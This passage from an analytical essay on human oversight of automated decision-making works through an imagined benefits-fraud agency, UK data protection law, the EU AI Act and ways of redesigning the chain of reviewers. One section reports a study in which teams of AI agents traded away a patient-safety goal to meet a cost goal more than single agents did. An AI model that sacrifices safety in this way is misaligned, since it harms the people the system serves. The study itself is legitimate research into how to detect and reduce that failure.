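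The change only partly removes the incentive to keep processes outside Article 22, though Shoosmiths expects it to remove that incentive. An agency no longer needs a human to make its decisions lawful, but it can still avoid the four safeguards by claiming that a human is involved. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* presents employers with the same choice: acknowledge that the process is automated and apply the safeguards, or make the human involvement meaningful.

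The regulator published draft guidance on this in March 2026, when it was still the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out five criteria that reviewers should meet each time they make a decision about a person. The table applies them to the caseworker working at two speeds and to the team leader.

| Criterion | Caseworker with 18 seconds | Caseworker with ten minutes | Team leader |
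|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision when it can still affect the outcome | In name only | Yes | In name only |
| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | On paper | Yes | Can block a debt but not change the finding |
| Has the training to understand the system and its limits | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
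| Takes account of the data behind the decision | Not in most cases | Yes | No, sees only names and sums |

The guidance also rejects ad hoc spot checks, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If caseworkers used their ten hours a month to read 60 files properly, the ICO would still regard the other 1,940 decisions as solely automated, and the claimants in those cases would be entitled to the safeguards.

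Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person affected. The engineers who designed the model do not count, and neither does a collections officer who hears the claimant's story after the deductions have begun. In the ICO's simple example of adequate involvement, a human resources manager reviews an automated record of late arrivals before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager can easily understand that record, but a caseworker given an unexplained score of 0.93 may take just as much care and still be unable to judge it.

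The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice. A new Information Commission replaced the ICO in September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

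The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a process is entirely automated only if it gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A team leader who signs sixty cases in ten minutes has that opportunity in each case, so the signature would pass this test even though it probably fails the ordinary one. Police forces must meet the ordinary test, but only for decisions with adverse effects. They can also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

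Ministers can also change the ordinary test by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a certain kind of case has meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to exclude mass confirmations or to declare that a hurried signature is enough.

### The Joint Committee's report

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), recommended a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee thinks reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to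 act on that view in the time available.

The committee's standard is more demanding than the ICO's list. A caseworker who sees the score before reading the file for ten minutes might meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still look only for evidence of fraud. The committee could reasonably ask what that caseworker would have concluded without the score.

Its recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

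### Rights that survive human involvement

Some duties remain even after an agency adds a genuine reviewer. Shoosmiths notes that people in the UK can object when a public authority processes their data for a task in the public interest. The authority must then stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds for continuing or needs the data for legal claims. Somebody has to consider the objection, so the right leads indirectly to human review, though that review may cover the agency's general practice rather than the claimant's own debt.

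Public law offers another route, which Huq thinks should cover officials who sign AI recommendations. It comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive ones, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. This left little time to select pupils, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

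The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the official should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far those inquiries must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. In the benefits chain, this means someone should know how often the flags are wrong and whether the model works for people with irregular jobs. Like the minister, an agency that had never measured the model's error rate would know of a possible problem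 without having found out how serious it was.

The duty is limited, however. Huq cites a 2014 case which held that authorities may largely decide what to investigate. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency that tested its model once and found it mostly accurate might well meet this standard, even if its caseworkers never opened a file.

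Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about it. Courts could adopt Huq's approach more easily, but it leaves claimants less certain about what they can demand. Under either approach, few people would seek judicial review over a debt of 900 euros. The Robodebt scheme also shows that an agency can lose individual cases and carry on as before, although a ruling by a higher court is harder to ignore.

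### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act avoids the original incentive by regulating high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The fraud model appears to fit this description.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

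Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, even if a caseworker made the final choice.

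In the benefits chain, the vendor would have to supply a score that caseworkers can interpret and override. The agency would have to train them and give them the authority to do so. Eighteen seconds per file seems hard to reconcile with "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time. The Act also requires the provider to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of it does not mean that they will resist it. An agency might try to comply with an on-screen warning, much like the one in capital letters that Detroit's detectives had.

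The Act also has a threshold that companies can try to exploit. A listed system may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. A vendor could claim that its model merely sorts files for the caseworker. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it should not help this vendor.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. The settlement in Robert Williams's case is stricter because it requires independent evidence as well as signatures.

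None of these duties applies to the benefits agency yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026, but amendments postponed them until December 2027, the date McClune (2026) gives in *AI's human in the loop means you*. McClune complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the human should be. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an agency that already uses a fraud model may have until then.

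### Presence without capacity

Ben Green objects that people cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, and Htin makes a similar argument about negligence law in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Htin argues that laws such as the AI Act require people to be present without ensuring that they can oversee anything, and that a regulator who requires a task humans cannot reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty. Social workers are in a particularly difficult position because people may blame them for ignoring an algorithm if a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they obey it.

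American courts often assess negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Htin thinks the formula breaks down for some AI systems. If a hospital uses a model because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, no amount of effort will let the doctor verify its output, so B is effectively infinite. The doctor may then escape liability, or a court may decide with hindsight that someone must have been careless.

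The benefits chain is an easier case. If a caseworker costs 30 euros an hour, ten minutes of reading costs five euros. Three flags in ten are wrong. If reading the file catches 60% of these errors, it prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.6 × 900 = 162 euros per flag. The precaution costs about a thirtieth of the harm it prevents, so an agency that refuses to pay for it would be careless by Hand's standard, whether or not a claimant could successfully sue. Htin's criticism is therefore strongest where the machine detects what people cannot, and weaker where people could find the errors if their employer gave them time.

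Htin would place the main duties on organisations. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities and train staff for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their products, and courts would presume negligence after an unexplained harm unless the developer had followed a recognised standard. The Joint Committee is similarly concerned that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to less powerful organisations that use their systems.

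Lawmakers can also specify what the reviewer must consider. Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, AI may not deny health care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Nobody could do this in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on the average claim. But Cigna says its software only matched codes, so an insurer in its position might argue that such denials involve no judgement of medical necessity and that the law therefore doesn't cover them.

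### Oversight as a tool of management

Organisations and lawmakers keep human oversight even though it often fails to catch errors. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, argues that it helps managers reconcile legal compliance with efficiency and decide who is accountable and liable. He distinguishes three roles that laws give the human: final decision-maker, system operator and supply chain input. Each role involves a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation.

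Article 22 of the GDPR seems written for a final decision-maker, and Article 14 of the AI Act for a system operator. The caseworker could be either. As a final decision-maker, the caseworker is responsible for the finding, which suits an agency that wants to say a human decided. As an operator, the caseworker is responsible for using the system properly, while the agency and vendor are responsible for the system itself. If the caseworker's findings also go back to the vendor as training data, the job may resemble the third role, in which human work is one more input. A manager can therefore change who is responsible for an error by changing the job description, even if the caseworker's daily work stays the same.

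Goldenfein overstates the evidence when he says that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in performance. In the trial described earlier, child protection workers made better decisions with an algorithm than without it, and apparently better ones than the algorithm would have made alone. But his argument about management does not depend on this claim. An organisation could value a reviewer both for catching errors and for taking responsibility, and would then have little reason to pay for more accuracy than the law requires.

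Some financial regulators now place less emphasis on the individual reviewer. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's recommended practice goes beyond having a human in the loop and describes six forms of oversight, including direct approval of every decision and arrangements in which people handle only the exceptions. Under this practice, institutions should choose among the six according to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, and senior managers should set clear boundaries for AI and provide enough resources.

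This places responsibility with the people who can change the workload or withdraw the model. It also suits banking, because British regulators can already sanction named senior managers for failures in the areas they run. The imaginary benefits agency has no such arrangement, so overall accountability there could easily mean the agency apologises and nobody in particular has to explain the 18 seconds. Even a well-run bank would need someone to investigate a customer's complaint, since the executive responsible for a million automated decisions will not know that one of them counted the same wages twice.

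## How to keep the people in a chain morally engaged

The law mostly leaves organisations to work out how to make human review effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reviewer needs. To notice a problem, the person must have the right information, pick out the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To correct it, they need authority, skill, willingness and a remedy that is practical in the time available. A caseworker with 18 seconds per file has the authority but lacks almost all of the other requirements.

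Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between correcting single outputs, watching for patterns across many cases and checking compliance with the rules, tasks that may need different people. They applied the framework to four examples, including hiring and air traffic control, but did not test whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes. Designers can meet the needs on the list in several ways, but researchers have tested only a few of these on people who relay AI outputs.

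### Contact with the claimant

Everyone after the caseworker in the benefits chain knows the claimant only as a name and an amount of money. The agency could reduce this distance by having the caseworker phone claimants before accusing them, or by putting the claimant's version of events at the front of the file. Either step could supply facts the model lacks, and would remind the caseworker that the claimant has to live on the money.

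Milgram's participants obeyed less often when the learner sat in the same room. Contact can also make people work harder. In a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Adam Grant and colleagues, university fundraisers who briefly met a student whose scholarship they had helped to fund later raised much more money than those who had not.

The eight tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* were closer to being human relays. For three months they reviewed an AI learning assistant's anonymised conversations with 159 students. They missed contact with the students, so the researchers added a way to send a student a message. This helped little, probably because the students stayed anonymous and could not reply. A standard letter inviting claimants to comment may help just as little unless the caseworker reads and answers their comments.

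Contact reduces claimants' privacy and may lead the caseworker to favour whoever is most sympathetic. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, people who had imagined how a seriously ill girl felt were more likely to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with greater need. A claimant who writes well could benefit in the same way. Asking every claimant the same questions and checking whether people with similar evidence get similar findings would limit this bias. None of these studies measured whether contact helps people catch an AI's errors.

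### One owner for each decision

One of Gaube and colleagues' examples is an AI that scores recorded job interviews. Writing down who was supposed to do what revealed a risk that neither of the two official overseers would end up responsible. The obvious remedy is to make one named person responsible for each decision.

Naming a responsible person may achieve little by itself. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, making people responsible for the decision did not lead them to check more or choose better. People who share a monitoring task do check more when they expect feedback on their own performance, so naming a responsible person probably works better when somebody reviews that person's results.

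Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested ownership in much more detail, but only in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than an average of $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone treated had sepsis, so the agents had to sacrifice one of the goals.

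A team of one manager agent and eight coder agents usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. How a model behaves alone, or on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

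Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document. Naming a lead without the document often helped, but less consistently.

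Their analysis of the sepsis task suggests why. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. This difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The safety lead's advantage over an ordinary team shrank from 26 points to 6. The document's advantage barely changed, so it probably worked by making the agents more cautious. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

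These results are a reason to try a safety lead in a human office, but weak evidence that one would work there. AI agents don't get tired or fear for their jobs, and the ones tested here all came from one company's family of models. The safety score also counted only the sepsis cases caught, so software that treated every patient would have scored perfectly. The teams with a lead were more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

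The most useful detail for a human chain is the lead's power to fix problems outside its own task. The owner of a benefits decision should likewise be able to get a faulty wage record corrected, as well as clear the claimant it affects. Without such powers, a named owner is mainly someone convenient to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied overseers whose decision-support system restricted what they could do, and found that the restriction did not change how responsible they held the AI or its developer. It recommends designing oversight to give people the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. In the benefits agency, this also means putting the manager's name on the decision about how many files each caseworker must handle.

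### Removing links that add nothing

A step in the chain is worth keeping if the person doing it sees something that earlier people did not, or can change something they could not. The analyst meets neither condition. The team leader can stop a debt but never sees the evidence.

Removing the team leader's signature would save only about five hours a month on 1,800 confirmed cases. The larger benefit is that caseworkers could no longer assume a team leader would catch their mistakes. The evidence for this benefit is indirect. It comes from the experiments on shared monitoring and from AI agents that behaved more cautiously alone than in teams.

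The drawback is that nobody would check a careless or corrupt caseworker. The agency could have an independent person reread one in twenty confirmed files in full, without seeing the caseworker's finding. This second reader should also have another source, such as the employer's payroll records, to avoid missing the same things as the caseworker.

### Making an accusation take more effort than clearing someone

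Reviewers correct fewer of an AI's mistakes when an override takes more effort than a confirmation. An agency could reverse this by requiring a caseworker to give written reasons before accusing someone of fraud. If nobody did so within ten working days, the AI's flag would lapse and the claimant would keep the money.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, show why designers should think about the default. They asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked exams, and then to design a better interface on paper. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Two of the four groups therefore designed interfaces that didn't require them to accept or reject each test. Faas and colleagues suggest including a button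 for changing a grade but none for accepting it.

That is sensible for exams, where most grades are probably right and a student can query the others. The same design in the benefits chain would turn every unread flag into an accusation. The default should depend on who suffers if nobody acts.

None of these studies tested a default of no action on people who relay AI outputs. This default would delay the recovery of money from real fraudsters, and some flags would lapse only because of a backlog. Caseworkers might also clear guilty claimants to avoid writing reasons, or have a language model write them. The agency could require caseworkers to cite a specific payment and at least one piece of evidence other than the score, both of which somebody could check later.

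### Judging first, with information from elsewhere

The agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a provisional finding, so that the score doesn't shape how the caseworker reads the file. The evidence is mixed. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that interfaces designed to make people think, such as by asking for their decision before showing the AI's, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, though participants liked these interfaces least. But in the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged first did no better when the AI failed.

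Judging first may work better when people also have independent information about who is wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, a tool warns the manager when poor audio or transcription errors make an applicant's score unreliable. A benefits agency could similarly warn caseworkers that two wage entries have the same reference number, or that an employer has just changed its payroll format. Calling the employer would provide more independent evidence, but it takes time and could tell the employer that the claimant is under suspicion.

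Caseworkers should also know how often the model is wrong. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud with a tool that highlighted important information. Some were told the tool was 100% reliable, others 90% or 80%, and the rest were told nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. With so few people in each group, the study provides little evidence about smaller differences, and following a tool less is not always an improvement. In *Check the box!*, people who were told about the system's errors checked somewhat more and thought their decisions were better, but they did not choose better applicants.

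People can also gradually lose their independent judgment. Some of the tutors enjoyed learning from the AI's conversations, which made a repetitive job more interesting. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* warns that people who learn their standards from a system become less able to judge it. Caseworkers could guard against this by regularly deciding some cases without ever seeing a score.

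### A limit on the number of cases

None of this is possible in 18 seconds. The agency should therefore forward only as many flags as its caseworkers have time to read. At present it fixes the list at 2,000 and lets the time per file shrink.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept AI outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. In his research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people then missed even obvious errors. If caseworkers' reliance grows in the same way, a lighter caseload would help new caseworkers more than those who have trusted the model for years, so the two groups would need separate tests.

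More time is also not enough to keep people interested. The tutors had to comment on only five conversations a week, out of 2,493 over the term, and found the workload manageable. One still called the job "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because it did not seem to help students.

A limit on caseloads means that some fraud will go unexamined, as already happens among the 98% of claims the agency does not flag. Admitting this is more honest than pretending that somebody has read 2,000 files. The studies described here did not test how caseload affects the number of AI errors reviewers catch.

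### Refusing without being punished or bypassed

The strongest legal model for protecting people who refuse is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers people who work through digital platforms such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), Article 10 requires qualified staff to monitor and evaluate automated systems, and gives them special protection from adverse treatment. The law firm Ogletree Deakins quotes the requirement that these staff have the "competence, training, and authority" to do the job, including to override automated decisions.

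This protection is too new for anyone to know whether protected staff refuse more often. It covers people whose job is to oversee a platform's systems, so if lawmakers copied it for public agencies, it still might not cover a caseworker who only confirms flags. An agency could extend the protection itself by barring managers from using override rates in decisions about pay or promotion unless an independent review finds that the overrides were wrong.

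Protecting caseworkers who refuse does little good if the software quietly sends the refused file to somebody more compliant. The file should stay closed unless a named senior official reads the reasons for the refusal, reopens the file in writing, and takes responsibility for the decision. This still lets the agency overrule a caseworker who refuses out of prejudice or stubbornness, but it leaves a record. It also lets a caseworker refuse without the confrontation that Milgram's participants dreaded.

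### Colleagues who disagree aloud

Milgram's participants rarely continued to the maximum shock once two fellow teachers had refused. A weekly meeting about doubtful files could give caseworkers similar support and might reveal that five of them had seen the same doubled wage entry. Caseworkers should record their own findings before the meeting so that their judgements stay independent.

The tutors valued a page where they could share conversations with each other. They also noticed that they were giving the AI contradictory feedback, and asked for a common standard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* concludes that an interface can help people discuss a standard but cannot supply one, so somebody in the organisation has to choose it and take responsibility for it. If caseworkers disagree about whether a late letter counts as dishonesty, and their meeting ends without a rule,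 each claimant's outcome will depend on which caseworker handles the file.

Talking can also go wrong. Group chat did not reliably make the teams of AI agents safer, and human colleagues may settle on the most confident person's view. One group in Faas and colleagues' study designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny exam answers, which they thought would be extremely motivating. A similar board in a benefits office would raise staff morale by making fun of claimants.

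### News of what happened afterwards

Nobody in the benefits chain learns which debts were wrong. Similarly, the tutors' most persistent complaint was that they could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers used that feedback to change the AI only once. Better screens did not solve this, because the tutors' work still had little effect on the AI's behaviour.

The agency could send caseworkers the results of appeals, but feedback on each case as it is decided may do harm when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications about searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. This shift was larger when they learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback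 confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Summaries after a batch of items did not detectably enlarge the shift, but all the estimates for them came from a single publication.

In most of those experiments, only 2% to 5% of items were targets, whereas 30% of the benefits agency's flags are wrong. A better model would increase the danger by making wrong flags rarer. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals miss rare fake IDs, also found no support for feedback as a remedy. It adds that immediate feedback is impossible in real security work, because if the truth were already known, nobody would need a human screener.

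A benefits agency learns the truth about some cases months later, when a tribunal decides them. But appeals reveal only false accusations. A guilty claimant whom the caseworker cleared has no reason to appeal, so caseworkers who hear only about appeals could become too lenient. A monthly summary should therefore also include the results of reinvestigating a random sample of closed cases, both confirmed and cleared.

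### Planting known errors

Appeals are slow, and most people with a wrong debt may never appeal. The agency can measure errors sooner by planting files with known answers, as the EDPS checklist suggests. Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage. Screeners find out how they did, and managers can measure each person's performance.

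Planting may also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared among similar shapes in only one display in ten. When the researchers added displays known to contain a T and told the students the answer afterwards, the students found more of the other Ts without noticeably more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that this worked by making the target seem more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. Caseworkers who often see a planted doubled wage entry may therefore get better at spotting doubled wages but not other errors.

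The planted errors therefore need to vary. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most AI systems catch blatant planted errors more often than subtle ones. People may have different weaknesses, but an agency that planted only obvious contradictions would probably overestimate how well its caseworkers catch errors. The agency should also remove some documents, such as the letter in which an employer admits a mistake, and see who asks for them.

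The measured catch rate is also more precise when the agency plants more files. If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. For one caseworker who received ten, the margin is about 30 points either way, which is far too wide to justify a reprimand or a bonus. After a year at ten files a month, the margin narrows to about nine points. Staff should know that the agency plants files, and the software must withdraw them before anybody sends a letter or takes money.

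Agencies also need this figure for planning. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-assisted checks of food-benefit payments in the United States and assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. In the simulation, when AI checks accompany ordinary reviews, 24 jurisdictions meet the target for payment errors if staff correct 60% of these flagged errors, and 27 do if staff correct all of them. An agency could use planted errors to measure its staff's correction rate instead of assuming it.

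### What engagement costs the reviewer

A caseworker who reads claimants' letters and phones them will find the job harder to bear than one who clicks through scores. Nurses and ethicists use the term moral distress for the strain people feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution prevents them from doing it. The Robodebt staff who warned that people did not owe the money and then watched the letters go out were in that position. Giving staff more contact with claimants without more power over the outcome would make such distress more common.

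Even people with the power to change a result can find it unpleasant to do so. One participant in Faas and colleagues' study felt bad about lowering students' marks, because without the correction "they would have more points and I screwed them up". Another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience. If caseworkers feel the same way, they will tend to choose the kinder correction, which protects claimants but makes it harder to treat them equally.

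Gaube and colleagues also warn that organisations can use overseers as scapegoats for design failures. Planted errors and named owners make this easier, because they produce a record of who missed what. The agency should therefore judge caseworkers only on errors that someone could have found in the file in the time available, and attribute the rest to the model or the manager.

### The benefits chain redesigned

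The new chain has fewer people in it, and each can change more.

| Link | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Forwards the 2,000 highest scores | Gone; software forwards as many flags as staff have time for |
| Caseworker | Sees the score, then has 18 seconds to decide | Reads the file, records a view, sees the score and its grounds, and phones the claimant before any accusation |
| Team leader | Signs cases in batches | No longer signs; leads the weekly meeting on doubtful files |
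| Safety lead | Did not exist | Works outside the recovery department, rereads a sample of files, plants errors and can suspend the model |
| Collections officer | Can change only the instalments | Can pause a deduction and send new evidence to the caseworker, who must reply |
| Manager | Sets a monthly quota | Signs for the caseload and publishes the error rate |

Suppose caseworkers spend ten minutes reading each file, then clear 60% of the wrong flags and mistakenly clear 5% of the correct ones. They would clear 360 of the 600 wrong flags and 70 real frauds, leaving 1,570 claimants to phone. If each call takes 15 minutes and the calls expose half of the 240 remaining wrong flags, 120 people would wrongly lose money, compared with 600 if caseworkers confirmed flags as a matter of routine.

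This takes about 726 hours a month. At 30 euros an hour, it costs roughly 21,800 euros, or 45 euros for each wrong 900-euro debt it prevents. An agency with only 200 hours could review about 550 flags to the same standard and should forward no more than that. The rates are invented, and the agency would have to replace them with its own measurements.

It should also introduce the changes at different times in different offices. If every office got the phone calls, the new default and the safety lead on the same day, nobody could tell which had helped.

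### What to measure

The safety lead should collect the figures, because a manager who answers for recoveries has a reason to prefer flattering ones.

| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Share of planted wrong flags that caseworkers clear | It falls over time, or is much lower for missing documents than for visible contradictions |
| Wrong overrides | Share of flags with proven fraud that caseworkers clear | It differs between groups of claimants with similar evidence |
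| Time per case | The whole spread of times, as well as the average | Many findings take less than a minute |
| What happens to those who refuse | Pay, promotion, transfers and departures, compared with equally accurate colleagues; how often officials reopen refused files | Accurate refusers leave sooner, or officials reopen most of their files |

The first two measures should be interpreted together, because a caseworker who clears everybody catches every planted error. The difference between them is *d*, and the agency should recalculate whether review helps each time it changes the model. The agency can use time per case to prove that nobody read a file, but not that somebody read it attentively. The last measure will involve few people, so the safety lead should also interview those who leave.

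### When to remove the relay

Some relays will fail even in a well-designed chain. If caseworkers have enough time, independent information and real authority, and their *d* is still close to zero, their confirmation does little to protect anyone from the model's mistakes. The same is true where people cannot verify what the model detects.

An organization can remove a relay without letting the model make the decisions the relay used to confirm. If the benefits agency's caseworkers could not reduce the number of false accusations, the agency would have to stop using the model to accuse people. It could still use the scores to decide whom to ask for more documents, as long as nobody lost money for being slow to reply.

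Where the model is accurate enough alone and mistakes are easy to reverse, the organisation should automate the decision openly. Its letter would say that software made the decision, give the grounds and name a senior official who is responsible for the system. Anyone who objected would keep their money until a person with the power to change the decision had investigated. When the agency found one error, it would search for others like it and repay the people affected without waiting for appeals. Equinet describes a similar duty in the platform work directive, under which a company has two weeks to correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights and must pay compensation if it cannot.

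Keeping a person in the chain may still be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, either because the decision is as serious as a prison sentence or because staff might refuse openly wrongful orders. Neither reason applies when the person has only 18 seconds and a button marked "confirm".
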